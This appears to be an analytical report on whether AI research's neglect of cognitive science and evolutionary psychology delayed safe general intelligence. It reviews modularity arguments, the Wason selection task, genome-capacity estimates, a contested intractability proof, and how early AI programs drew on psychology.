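# Has AI's neglect of cognitive science and evolutionary psychology held back safe general intelligence?

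## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do things for which people need a mind, such as reasoning, seeing, learning and holding a conversation. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy, anthropology and computer science. The two fields started together. Abrahamsen and Bechtel's *History and core themes* (2012) lists AI, cognitive psychology and linguistics among the founding disciplines of cognitive science. It reports that the psychologist George Miller dated the birth of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, when he spoke at a symposium in Massachusetts about the limits of immediate memory. On the same day, Noam Chomsky spoke there about the grammar of natural languages, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon about the first working AI program,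 which discovered proofs in elementary logic.

Since at least 1983, critics have complained that AI researchers paid little attention to what others were learning about the mind. A later version of the complaint adds evolutionary psychology, the research programme that explains mental mechanisms as solutions to problems our ancestors faced. The basic charge is that AI neglected cognitive science and evolutionary psychology, and that this held back progress toward safe general intelligence.

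### Who makes the charge

The computer scientist Martin Ringle made an early version of the claim in *Psychological Studies and Artificial Intelligence* (1983). He found that AI researchers took their ideas about thinking from intuition and introspection, and rarely cooperated with experimental psychologists. Pat Langley, an AI researcher who builds computer models of human thinking, says more bluntly in an undated set of slides, *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines*, that the link with psychology has faded, "hurting our ability to build artifacts that exhibit human-level intelligence".

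Eliezer Yudkowsky, now best known for his warnings about AI, brought evolution into the debate. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a chapter not published until 2007, said that "the wrong kind of simplicity" had crippled the field. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the anthropologist John Tooby (2015) thought that AI researchers had run into a barrier they could not see, because they pictured intelligence as a single substance and assumed they just needed more of it. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the late 1990s that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections among many simple units, lack structure that human minds have from the start.

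These people differ on what knowledge AI has neglected. Ringle wanted AI researchers to use psychologists' experiments. Langley means the psychology of reasoning and problem solving, and he thinks neuroscience has contributed comparatively little to AI beyond low-level perception and action. Yudkowsky and Tooby mean the mind's design as shaped by natural selection. A reader can therefore accept Langley's complaint and reject Tooby's.

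They also disagree about when the neglect happened. Ringle traces it back to the celebrated early programs. Langley (2022) writes in *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning* that early machine learning had close contact with cognitive psychology and later lost it. So the claim that AI ignored psychology can be checked only if it specifies a period.

### What the two fields study

Cognitive scientists try to work out what the mind stores, in what form, and what it does with the contents. For example, most people cannot repeat the digits 149217761860 after one hearing, because immediate memory has room for about seven items. Anyone who notices that the digits form three famous years (1492, 1776, 1860) can repeat them easily. Miller called this recoding "chunking". Cognitive scientists also time people's reactions, study patients with brain injuries, watch infants and write computer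 simulations. They do not agree on a single theory. Abrahamsen and Bechtel describe a long division between researchers who model thought as rules operating on symbols and those who model it as statistics in a neural network, and they find few core commitments that all cognitive scientists share.

Evolutionary psychologists also ask why people have such a mechanism at all. The most relevant school here is that of John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who reject what they call the Standard Social Science Model, the view that the mind is a general learner that culture fills with content.

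Their central notion is the adaptation, a trait that natural selection built because it helped ancestors reproduce. Yudkowsky uses the usual example, the eye, to explain why complicated adaptations are nearly the same in every member of a species. If the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each depended on a separate gene, and each gene occurred in only 20% of people, the chance of being born with all five parts would be 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. An eye with a part missing is of little use, so selection could hardly have favoured any of the parts unless the others were already common. If the mind has organs as intricate as the eye, then by the same reasoning all healthy people should share their basic plan.

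A module is a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of problem. The textbook example is face recognition, which many psychologists think has its own machinery. But Yudkowsky cites evidence from brain-damaged patients that people who acquire very fine visual expertise of other kinds also use this machinery. If so, "face module" is too narrow a name.

Core knowledge is the early expectations about objects, agents, number and space that many developmental psychologists credit to infants. A baby of a few months looks longer, as if surprised, when a toy seems to pass through a solid wall. Brenden Lake and colleagues drew on such ideas in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which listed "core cognitive ingredients" of human thought. They found that the deep learning systems of the time (neural networks with many layers) lacked many of these ingredients.

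An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others before it sees data. For example, when a father points across a field and says "rabbit", his daughter takes the word to mean the whole animal, although nothing she has heard rules out the ears or the hopping. A learner with no inductive bias could not generalise at all, so everyone in this dispute accepts that some is needed. They disagree about how much engineers should build in, and whether human biases are the right ones.

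The rival approach is scaling, which means improving a model by adding computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) rather than by designing knowledge into it. For example, the makers of a phone program that suggests the next word of a message could write grammar rules into it. They would be scaling if they left the rules out and instead trained a much larger version on far more text.

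### Which intelligence

"General intelligence" has two meanings, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble.

People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on number series and puzzles with shapes. Psychologists summarise this shared tendency with a statistic called the g factor, and IQ scores estimate where a person stands on it. The g factor describes variation in a population, so if everybody had exactly the same abilities, there would be no g factor to calculate, even though people could still talk, plan and recognise their relatives.

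AI researchers mostly use "general intelligence" to mean competence across a wide range of tasks, including new ones, rather than the g factor. Langley wrote in *Cognitive Architectures and General Intelligent Systems* (2006) that the field originally aimed at systems with human capacities "across many different domains" but had largely given up that aim in favour of separate specialities. Yudkowsky contrasts this kind of intelligence with the g factor, writing that AI has to explain the complexity that separates a human from an amoeba, and that the difference between a clever person and a slightly less clever one is superficial by comparison.

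From here on, this report uses the second meaning. It leaves open how a system gets its range, which might come from a single learning method or from many specialised parts. A definition that assumed either answer would decide much of the dispute in advance. Facebook AI's *human and machine intelligence*, an undated industry page, leans toward specialised parts and suggests that intelligence may be "a collection of tricks", each tied to a particular environment and biological problem.

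### Four claims in one

The charge sounds like one accusation, but it contains four claims, and any of them can be false while others are true.

1. Neglect: AI researchers ignored what cognitive scientists and evolutionary psychologists knew.
2. Soundness: that knowledge was available at the time, and it was correct.
3. Speed: researchers who used it would have built general systems sooner.
4. Safety: researchers who used it would have built systems that are easier to control.

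Neglect is partly a matter of degree, and both critics and defenders of AI's record could cite the same review. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the exchange of ideas between AI and cognitive science, traces many AI breakthroughs to cognitive theories. It also finds that AI progress has mostly been about practical performance on tasks, while its cognitive foundations remain fragmented.

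Neglect can also be harmless. Yudkowsky himself came to think that he had relied too heavily on the human example. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) compares his younger self to someone who does not understand flight and so assumes that a flying machine needs feathers. On this view, an engineer who understands intelligence can build it in almost any shape and need not copy incidental features of the human mind.

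The soundness of the neglected findings gets less attention than it deserves. A finding must have been available at the time to count as neglected, so a result from 1995 is not evidence of neglect in 1970. It must also have been definite enough to program. "Immediate memory holds about seven items" is a solid result, but it gives a programmer very little idea of how to represent those items in a machine, or whether the limit is worth copying. Where cognitive scientists disagree, as they do over symbols and statistics, an AI researcher who wanted to follow their advice would first have had to pick a side.

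The critics' claims about the speed of progress vary in strength. Langley says only that renewed links with psychology would aid progress. Tooby made the much stronger claim that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, so looking for one wastes time. If scaling alone produced a broadly competent system, that would be strong evidence against Tooby's claim, unless specialised programs turned up inside the system. It would be little evidence against Langley's, because a system that took seventy years to arrive might have taken fifty with closer links to psychology.

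Safety here mostly means alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Not every critic claims that neglect of cognitive science and evolutionary psychology has held back safety. Tooby's essay is about stalled progress. He saw the danger in people who use machines as weapons, and he attributed fear of the machines themselves to our habit of projecting primate dominance struggles onto them. Yudkowsky did treat psychology as a safety matter. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* sets out his design for a benevolent AI at length and analyzes how an AI's psychology is likely to differ from a human's. A developer would therefore study human psychology partly to stop expecting it in a machine.

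### Faster is not the same as safer

The speed claim can be true in a way that counts against the safety claim. Suppose a discovery about human memory would have let a laboratory build a capable general system five years earlier. Alignment researchers would then have had five fewer years to work, and the discovery might not have helped them. If alignment is hard, the neglect may therefore have improved safety by delaying general intelligence.

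The critics' own writings contain cases where help with building an AI would make the result less safe. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky re-examined a goal system he had designed for an AI in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out the human species by turning everything within reach into generic tools. Good advice that got that design working sooner would have been disastrous. Tooby described animals like us as motivated intelligences that can take action. He said that the AI systems of 2015 were at most trivially motivated, and called it insane to make them otherwise. Yet he urged engineers to learn from evolved minds, which are motivated, and an engineer who did so too thoroughly would build the kind of AI he warned against.

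Making a system more capable need not conflict with making it safe. Many developers train their systems on people's ratings of the answers. Psychologists know a fair amount about how people misjudge what they read, and a developer who used that knowledge might get a system that is more useful and less likely to mislead.

### What could settle it

The speed and safety claims are both counterfactual. They compare actual history with one in which AI researchers read more psychology and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can run that alternative history, and it is unclear which findings researchers would have used, from what year, and what they would have given up to make room for them. Time spent on experiments with human subjects is time not spent on other work, such as improving algorithms or collecting more data, so the fair comparison is between psychology and the best alternative use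 of the same people.

In his slides, Langley attributes AI's drift away from psychology partly to faster processors and larger memories, which favoured blind search and statistical methods. Faster processors also improved AI directly. If neglect and progress rose together after 1990, say, that would be very little evidence of whether neglect helped or hindered progress, because faster computing increased both.

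The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on a different part of the charge. A theoretical argument can show that some kind of system is impossible, or that every learner needs certain biases, if its premises hold for real machines. Documents, from old papers to citation counts, can show what AI researchers read and acknowledged. That is strong evidence about whether they neglected cognitive science and evolutionary psychology, but it doesn't show whether neglect slowed progress. A case history can trace a single idea from a psychology laboratory into a working program, as Ringle does with Newell and Simon's studies of how people solve problems, though historians of a field tend to remember the borrowings that succeeded and forget those that wasted years of work.

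Nobody can rerun the history of AI with more attention to cognitive science and evolutionary psychology, so experiments are the closest substitute. A team builds two systems that differ only in one piece of human-like knowledge, trains both, and compares them. The result holds for that piece of knowledge in systems of that size, and it may change in larger systems. Observing finished systems shows how far the field has got and where its products fail, but not how it would have done had it drawn more on those two sciences.

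Even observing what an AI system can do takes some care. Researchers now commonly use tests that psychologists designed for people, and Voudouris (2025) warns in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that such tests can make a system appear to have abilities it lacks or hide abilities it has. Researchers who study animal minds have struggled with the same problem for decades, and Voudouris recommends that AI researchers borrow their methods.

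## The argument from evolved minds

The boldest support for the charge is theoretical. Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that evolution shows what a mind has to be like. If they are right, no single method produces general intelligence, and AI researchers who ignored evolution spent decades looking for one.

Tooby and Cosmides made this argument at length in 1992, Yudkowsky brought it into AI ten years later, and Tooby restated it in 2015. Its first premise is that natural selection builds minds out of many specialised mechanisms. Tooby and Cosmides add that a general-purpose learner would face too many possibilities to do the same work. The conclusion is that no single principle yields intelligence, so anyone who wants to build it should find out how evolved minds divide tasks among their mechanisms. Hardly anyone disputes a weak version of these claims, but the conclusion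 depends on a strong version, which has much less evidence behind it.

### Many mechanisms

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence, the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, the ability to work out solutions to new ones. A rice cooker that senses when the rice is done has a little dedicated intelligence, and animals have a great deal. A desert ant that has wandered far over ground without landmarks walks home in a straight line, because its nervous system has added up the directions and distances of the outward trip. A male mouse often kills pups that are not his, but mating starts a timer in his brain that counts the days of a pregnancy, and he stops killing several days before any pups of his own could arrive. The ant can't use its navigation system to solve other problems, and neither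 can the mouse use his timer for them.

Cosmides and Tooby think that people have a large stock of such programs too, for learning grammar, choosing mates, avoiding bad food, finding their way and hundreds of other jobs. They argue that the problems our ancestors faced differed too much for any single solution to work for all of them. The taste preferences a woman uses to pick food, for example, would not help her pick a husband. They draw the same lesson from the body, where the heart pumps blood, the liver breaks down poisons, and no all-purpose organ does both.

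Cosmides and Tooby accept that people improvise, but they call it a profound puzzle how improvisational intelligence is possible. Their tentative answer is that evolution bundled more and more dedicated programs into a larger system that regulates how information passes among them. They reject the traditional belief that improvisational intelligence is easy to design and "might soon be built into artificial systems".

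The weak form of the claim is that the brain has specialised parts, which nobody who has studied the visual system doubts. The strong form is that most human thought runs on programs with built-in content about things like mates, cheaters or snakes, and that experience alone could not have supplied this content.

### Too many possibilities

Suppose a robot has to choose an action ten times in a row, with ten options each time. It has 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, possible plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second would need nearly three hours to go through them. With twenty steps there are 10²⁰ plans, and the same computer would need about three million years. Computer scientists call this growth combinatorial explosion. Tooby and Cosmides gave a more lifelike example, which *From computers to cultivation* (Barrett, Pollet and Stulp, 2014) quotes in order to dispute it. A person who can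 do any of 100 things each minute has 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes and a trillion after six, too many for anyone to work out the consequences of each.

Learners face the same problem. Any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many grammars, so a child who considered them all would never learn to talk. Tooby and Cosmides concluded that the learner must start with knowledge that rules out most possibilities. Their main example was grammar, which they thought no general-purpose learner could acquire. Large language models have since made that example harder to defend.

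Tooby and Cosmides also argued that this knowledge must be specialised. A method that has to work on every problem can exploit only what all problems have in common, and the wider the range of problems, the less they share. A frog can catch insects with a simple detector in its retina because insects resemble each other in ways that animals in general do not. A mind with many specialised methods can keep the general ones as well, so on this reasoning it loses nothing by specialising. They allowed one exception, which was that a large amount of extra computation can sometimes make up for missing knowledge. That looked like a small concession in 1992, when nobody had enough computing power to do this.

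Tooby later summarized the argument as what he called the iron law of intelligence: a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. General ability therefore has to come from a bundle of "idiot savants", each specialized for one domain, such as spatial relations, contagion or the emotions on a face. Bundling them is difficult because the system has to determine when each program helps and when it hurts, translate between programs that store information in different formats, and resolve conflicts between them. Tooby experienced such a conflict halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling interfered with his need to reach a safe spot.

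The iron law resembles the No Free Lunch theorems in mathematics, which show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program sees the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next one. If every continuation is equally likely, guessing 0 does exactly as well as guessing 1, so the apparent pattern doesn't help. In the real world, though, patterns that have held for a while mostly continue, whether in weather, grammar or birdsong. A learner that expects this does better in almost every real setting, and worse only in hypothetical worlds unlike ours. So the iron law could hold across all conceivable problems and still matter little for the problems people care about. Measurements are needed to show how steep the trade-off is in practice, and Tooby offers none.

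Barrett and colleagues dispute this arithmetic. People need not plan a whole sequence of actions, because they can choose each step based on the last one. Their options at any moment also depend on what they have just done, so it is wrong to multiply as if they had a hundred new options every minute. Their surroundings narrow the options further. One team built robotic rat pups whose controllers moved them at random, and the pups still huddled as real ones do, simply because of the shape of their bodies and their enclosure. Barrett and colleagues call the argument from combinatorial explosion "Hegelian", after Hegel's supposed proof that no further planet could exist.

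I think the robot pups are weak evidence about how a person handles a courtship or a tax return. The point about choosing step by step is stronger.

If a rough rule of thumb eliminates eight of the robot's ten options at every step, only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ten-step plans remain. The rule could be as general as "drop whatever has failed before". Combinatorial explosion therefore shows that a mind needs guidance, but not whether that guidance has to come from evolved content, a programmer or earlier learning.

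It also creates a difficulty for Tooby and Cosmides themselves. People learn chess, calculus and how to drive, and our ancestors needed no program for any of these. Yudkowsky has pressed this point, although he thinks Tooby and Cosmides are much closer to the truth than the people they criticise. However many programs for ancestral tasks a mind contains, those programs alone cannot explain how it handles so many new tasks.

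### Physics envy

Yudkowsky applied the argument to AI. Physicists win Nobel Prizes by finding a simple layer beneath complicated events, and he thought AI researchers had "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple process that would explain all of intelligence. In his view, this described most of AI's first fifty years. Each camp picked one feature of thought, such as logic or parallel processing, and expected everything else to follow from it. But AI researchers already know that their bottom layer is ones and zeros, he argued, and their job is to build something interesting out of them.

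Yudkowsky found evidence in how AI researchers worked. They favoured search trees, neural networks and semantic networks (diagrams that store knowledge as labelled links between words), all of which a programmer can build from scratch without a stock of complicated parts. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, was more elaborate and had striking, if disputed, results. Later researchers hardly reused its techniques. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that they saw EURISKO as a failed theory of intelligence when they could have treated it as a useful part. But the reason may simply be, as he also noted, that Lenat's source code was not open and the design was too complex for anyone to rebuild in an afternoon.

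He thought the most damaging mistake was to imitate a high-level ability without the layers beneath it. He imagined engineers who do not know how a computer adds and try to store every sum as a separate fact. To cover every pair of 32-bit numbers, they would need 2⁶⁴ entries, about 18 billion billion. A real processor uses a few rules for combining binary digits. The example illustrates his point about missing layers very well, but it is weaker support for his case against simplicity, because a short, general rule works where a vast store of particular facts fails.

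Yudkowsky's own proposal had five levels: code, sensory systems, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. To show how much happens at the level of concepts, he asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. In less than a second, he pictured a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. His mind had somehow turned a flat triangle into a solid, noticed that sharp glass cuts, and rounded off the corners. A program that stores "light bulb" only as a label linked to other labels lacks the information to do this.

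The specialised parts Yudkowsky proposed differ from those of Tooby and Cosmides. He expected a mind to have parts for internal functions that every kind of thinking uses, more than parts for particular ancestral tasks. He compared them to the heart, which supplies blood the whole body depends on and is not an organ for running down prey. An AI researcher could accept this without believing in any evolved program for choosing mates or detecting cheats.

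Yudkowsky also claimed that AI had inherited blank-slate thinking from the Standard Social Science Model. Both the social scientists whom Tooby and Cosmides describe and many AI researchers prefer a general learner that gets its content from outside, but this resemblance is poor evidence of inheritance. An engineer who has never read any social science may like general methods because they are easy to write and work on many problems. Yudkowsky traced no line of influence, and he said that freeing AI from the model was more work than he wished to undertake in that paper.

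### Four cards

The best-known evidence for an evolved reasoning program comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number behind it breaks the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. Typically fewer than a quarter get it right, and in some early studies fewer than a tenth did.

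In another version of the task, the cards stand for four drinkers in a bar, where anyone who drinks beer must be over 19. The cards show beer, cola, 22 and 16. The logic is the same, yet roughly three-quarters of people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Psychologists call this a content effect because success depends on what the rule is about, not just on its logical form.

Familiarity is one obvious explanation, since most people know about drinking ages. Cosmides tested another in experiments published in 1989. She proposed that people have an evolved program for social contracts, in which someone may take a benefit only if they meet a requirement, and that this program detects cheats. To rule out familiarity, she invented rules that no participant could have met before. In one story, a man on a remote island may eat cassava root only if he has a tattoo on his face.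 About three-quarters of participants picked the right cards. When she presented an equally strange rule as a description of local habits, only about a fifth did.

She then reversed the rule to read "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root", which changed the cards that participants logically needed to check. Most still checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, who were the possible cheats. This is her best result, because a story that simply helped people reason logically should not have produced it.

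Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto replied in *Relevance Theory Explains the Selection Task* (1995) that the puzzle mostly measures how people understand the rule. They argued that listeners look for what makes a remark relevant and stop once they find something that does. People should therefore succeed whenever a violation is easy to imagine and worth knowing about, whether or not anyone can cheat. They tested this with a story in which a machine has been printing cards with the wrong letter behind the number 6, and the manager says he has now fixed it. More than half of the participants chose correctly, although the story involves no benefit, requirement or cheating.

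Cosmides and Tooby answered that the relevance account still needs something in the mind that recognises benefits and cheats. They and their colleagues also studied a patient with brain damage who reasoned poorly about social contracts but fairly well about safety rules of the same form, such as wearing a mask when handling a dangerous gas. This difference is hard to explain if a single process of comprehension handles both kinds of rule, although the evidence comes from only one patient.

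Large language models, neural networks trained to predict text, later made it possible to test reasoners that had not evolved. In *Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning*, Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2022) gave such models Wason's puzzle and other logic problems. Like people, the models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. Because the models did not evolve to detect cheats, a content effect by itself cannot prove that an evolved program exists. But the models learned from text written by people. If people have a cheat detector, that text would contain many traces of it, and a good imitator would pick them up. The result therefore weakens Cosmides' inference without showing that her conclusion about humans is false.

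### Doubts within psychology

Many psychologists reject the strong version of the claim about specialised mechanisms. Barrett and colleagues accept that the mind evolved, but doubt that anyone can infer its programs from behaviour. Defenders of evolutionary psychology reply that biologists make similar inferences. When zoologists photographed tiny interlocking gears in the legs of a jumping insect, they inferred what the gears were for without studying the genes behind them. Barrett and colleagues respond that researchers can see a gear, but only infer a cheat detector from what people do. Other researchers simulated a simple lobster nerve circuit and found more than 400,000 different ways to produce almost exactly the same rhythm. So steady behaviour need not come from one stable circuit that selection could have shaped.

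Barrett and colleagues make a similar objection about incest. Cosmides and Tooby argued that nobody could learn from experience that inbreeding harms children, because it would take a study lasting generations. Natural selection does act over that timescale, so they concluded that the knowledge must be evolved. Barrett and colleagues accept that children who grow up together tend to feel little sexual interest in each other later, which does look like an evolved mechanism. But they also describe the Nuer, cattle herders in Sudan, who sometimes defy their own incest rules. When a couple does this, the neighbours watch to see whether their children thrive. If they do, people regard the union as blessed, and over time the local rules change. An individual can therefore learn about the effects of inbreeding from a community that has watched the results over a long period.

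These objections weaken the claim that general learning could not produce such behaviour. They don't settle whether it does so in humans, and incest avoidance seems to come from a mixture of general learning and specialised mechanisms. The objections also bear on whether the advice that AI supposedly neglected was sound. An AI researcher who asked psychologists in the 1990s how many specialised programs to build would have got answers ranging from hundreds to hardly any. Barrett and colleagues would have added that the brain may not be much like a computer.

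### Three-quarters of a gigabyte

The size of the human genome seems to offer a way to avoid these disputes, since it limits how much of the brain's structure evolution can have specified. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this calculation prominent in AI with *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019).

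The human genome cannot contain a wiring diagram of the brain. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and recording a single bit about each would take nearly 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing only the target of each synapse would take 3.7 quadrillion bits, or some 600,000 genomes. A genome can hold a wiring diagram for a very small animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections, and a complete list of them would fit in about 15 kilobytes.

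People who favour general learning argue that whatever an adult knows beyond those 0.75 gigabytes must have come from experience, so evolution's main achievement was a compact recipe for a learner. They add that an engineer might find a recipe of that size too, and the system could then learn the rest from data.

Zador drew nearly the opposite lesson. Many animals can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth, long before they could have learned to from experience. The genome must therefore hold compressed rules for wiring a brain that already works. A rule such as "connect each cell to its near neighbours, and repeat" takes very little space and can wire millions of cells. Zador argued that the genome's limited capacity even helps, because it forces evolution to keep wiring rules that are useful in many situations. He urged AI researchers to study this innate wiring, since much of what we call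 learning in artificial networks corresponds to evolution rather than to learning within an animal's lifetime.

Both camps can cite the number in their support because it rules out a view that neither holds, that the genome encodes most of what an adult knows. Tooby and Cosmides never thought that genes specify each synapse. If only a tenth of the genome's capacity were available for a thousand specialised programs, each would still get 75 kilobytes, about as much as a text of 12,000 words, which is plenty for a detector of snakes or cheats. The calculation cannot show whether the space is used for one good learning method, a thousand narrow programs or some of each.

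### Feathers

Even if the human mind is as modular as Tooby and Cosmides think, an engineer may be free to build something else. Tooby and Yudkowsky, the two writers who brought the argument to AI, both admit this to some degree. Tooby says that evolution has explored only a tiny part of the space of possible programs, and he looks forward to new ones that work on quite different principles, though he still expects them to come in bundles. Yudkowsky called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template" in the same chapter where he accused AI of physics envy.

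Yudkowsky reasoned that evolution has no foresight. It cannot build a part that will become useful only later, so our ancestors acquired many complicated systems long before they had general intelligence. Because human designers can plan several parts together, he expected a successful AI project to start with a crude general intelligence, which would still need the right set of parts, and then make it more sophisticated.

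Yudkowsky later gave up more of the argument, as he recounts in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. After he put a draft of the 2002 chapter online, a reader named Emil Gilliam remarked that his plan for AI looked very much like his picture of the human mind, and asked whether he was staying too close to the human design. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design might be possible in theory, but that human engineers could not understand it well enough to build it. By 2008 he regarded that reply as an excuse, made because he still believed that an AI had to resemble the human mind.

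He changed his mind while trying to write a science-fiction story. Its plot turned on a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without thinking or evolving. Until then he had compared only natural selection and human intelligence, and had treated them as opposites. The third case showed him what all three had in common, which was that each narrows the future to a small range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process. He now saw the human mind as one example among many and no longer used it as his starting point.

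This may look like another case of physics envy, with one abstract idea replacing the messy details of how minds work. Roko, a commenter on the 2008 essay, made a similar objection, warning against the lure of a simple formalism and denying that every mind is an optimization process. Yudkowsky has a partial defence, because a simple account of what intelligence achieves is compatible with a messy account of how a machine achieves it. But if very different machinery can do the same work, as this defence allows, evidence about human machinery cannot show that AI researchers were wrong to look elsewhere.

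### A proof that learning cannot succeed

Another, more drastic argument does not depend on evolution. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like cognition by training a system on data. They infer that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys", and that AI is more useful as a source of theoretical tools for studying the mind. If they are right, neglect of psychology cannot have delayed human-like AI by much, because building it was never feasible.

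Their proof concerns a task they call AI-by-Learning. A learner receives examples of situations paired with what people did in them. It has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves as a person might. The standard is low, because the program only has to beat random guessing:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of behaviours that would count as human-like there, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would pass as human, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time, and the program must beat 1% by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex (n measures their size), but not too fast.

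Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You are given a source of examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to decide which is true. Computer scientists have shown that this is intractable, meaning that, given standard assumptions, no method can solve it in a reasonable time as the problem grows. But anyone with a fast machine for AI-by-Learning could solve it by giving the machine the examples and checking whether it found a program that beats chance. If it did, a perfect program must exist, and if it did not, there is none. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such machine can exist.

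Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that the proof describes its examples with one symbol that has two meanings. In the informal description, the symbol stands for the pattern of situations and behaviours found in human life, but in the formal proof it stands for any pattern at all. A machine that learns human behaviour might fail completely on arbitrary labels, in which case nobody could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If the machine must cope with every pattern, the proof holds, but it shows only that some functions cannot be learned, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

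Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reported on a talk by van Rooij and included a similar condition in the theorem itself, that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Developers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design.

Guerzhoy also tests the proof by replacing "human-like intelligence" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012.

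To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would first need an exact mathematical description of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. They might instead look for some part of human behaviour that no machine could learn. For instance, people can follow many algorithms, some of which are very hard to infer from their results. Guerzhoy doubts that this would work, because people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. The task may become easy if the training data include those written steps, and without them it may be hard for an uninteresting reason, as when a machine has to predict a message in a secret code without seeing the key.

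A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning system. Convolutional neural networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, seem to learn from photographs easily because their assumptions suit photographs. Some set of assumptions might suit human behaviour in a similar way. Tooby and Cosmides believe that evolution found one, in the form of many specialised programs, while people who favour scaling hope for a much simpler one. Guerzhoy claims only that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved that finding one is impossible.

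## What AI took from psychology: texts and citation counts

Pat Langley and Martin Ringle both want more psychology in AI, but they disagree about when its neglect began. Langley describes a close alliance that began in the 1950s, still produced new systems in the 1980s and then faded. Ringle wrote in 1983, when, by Langley's account, the alliance was still active, but he thought that little had changed since the field began.

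### One book, two histories

Each man could find support in *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 anthology of early AI papers. It includes Newell and Simon's account of their General Problem Solver, which both critics admire. It also includes a paper by Herbert Gelernter and colleagues on a program that proved theorems in school geometry, which Ringle uses as an example of neglect.

Newell and Simon gave people problems in symbolic logic, asked them to think aloud and studied the transcripts. They found that people often compare their present situation with the one they want, pick out a difference and look for an action that reduces it. If they can't take that action yet, making it possible becomes a new, smaller goal. A man who wants to hang a picture needs a nail in the wall, and he needs a hammer to drive it in, so he asks his neighbour for one. This method is called means-ends analysis, and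 the General Problem Solver applied it to logical formulas.

The two men then compared the program's record of its steps with the transcript of a person working on the same problem, a technique known as protocol analysis. AI researchers kept using the technique. The designers of MECHO, a later program for mechanics problems, used it to make the program better at focusing on the important features of a problem.

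Means-ends analysis was older than computers. Simon (1992) wrote that the psychologists Otto Selz and Karl Duncker had explored it, Selz in 1913 and Duncker in 1945. So AI researchers took an idea with a history in psychology, checked it against new data from people and put it into a program. According to Ringle, means-ends analysis became the basis for much of the work on planning and robotics over the next two decades.

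Ringle's examples of neglect are just as real. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program without referring to any study of how people play. It improved by playing against itself and adjusting the weight it gave to features of the board. Gelernter's program worked backwards from the theorem and used a diagram to discard steps that were plainly false, much as a pupil might, but its designers based this on their own idea of how people do geometry, not on experiments. Gelernter and his colleagues complained that psychologists offered them "neither aid nor comfort" because they had yet to describe intelligent behaviour satisfactorily. If so, there was little useful psychology for them to neglect, though Newell and Simon faced the same gap in the same years and filled part of it by collecting their own data.

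Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, is harder to excuse. In 1979 he advised anyone building a learning program to begin by observing or defining the ability they wanted to understand. His own program imitated the way pupils learn from a teacher's similes, yet he cited no research by educational psychologists on how pupils acquire concepts. Ringle concludes that Winston relied on his own intuition.

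Although Langley talks of an alliance, he writes that only "a few researchers" in the 1950s realised that computers might reproduce high-level thought. Some of them took inspiration from people without trying to model the details. The fully psychological approach was strongest at Carnegie Tech, where Newell and Simon worked, though researchers elsewhere respected it. A historical essay published by Solar Protocol points out that others tried to imitate the brain's synapses in neural networks rather than simulate the mind.

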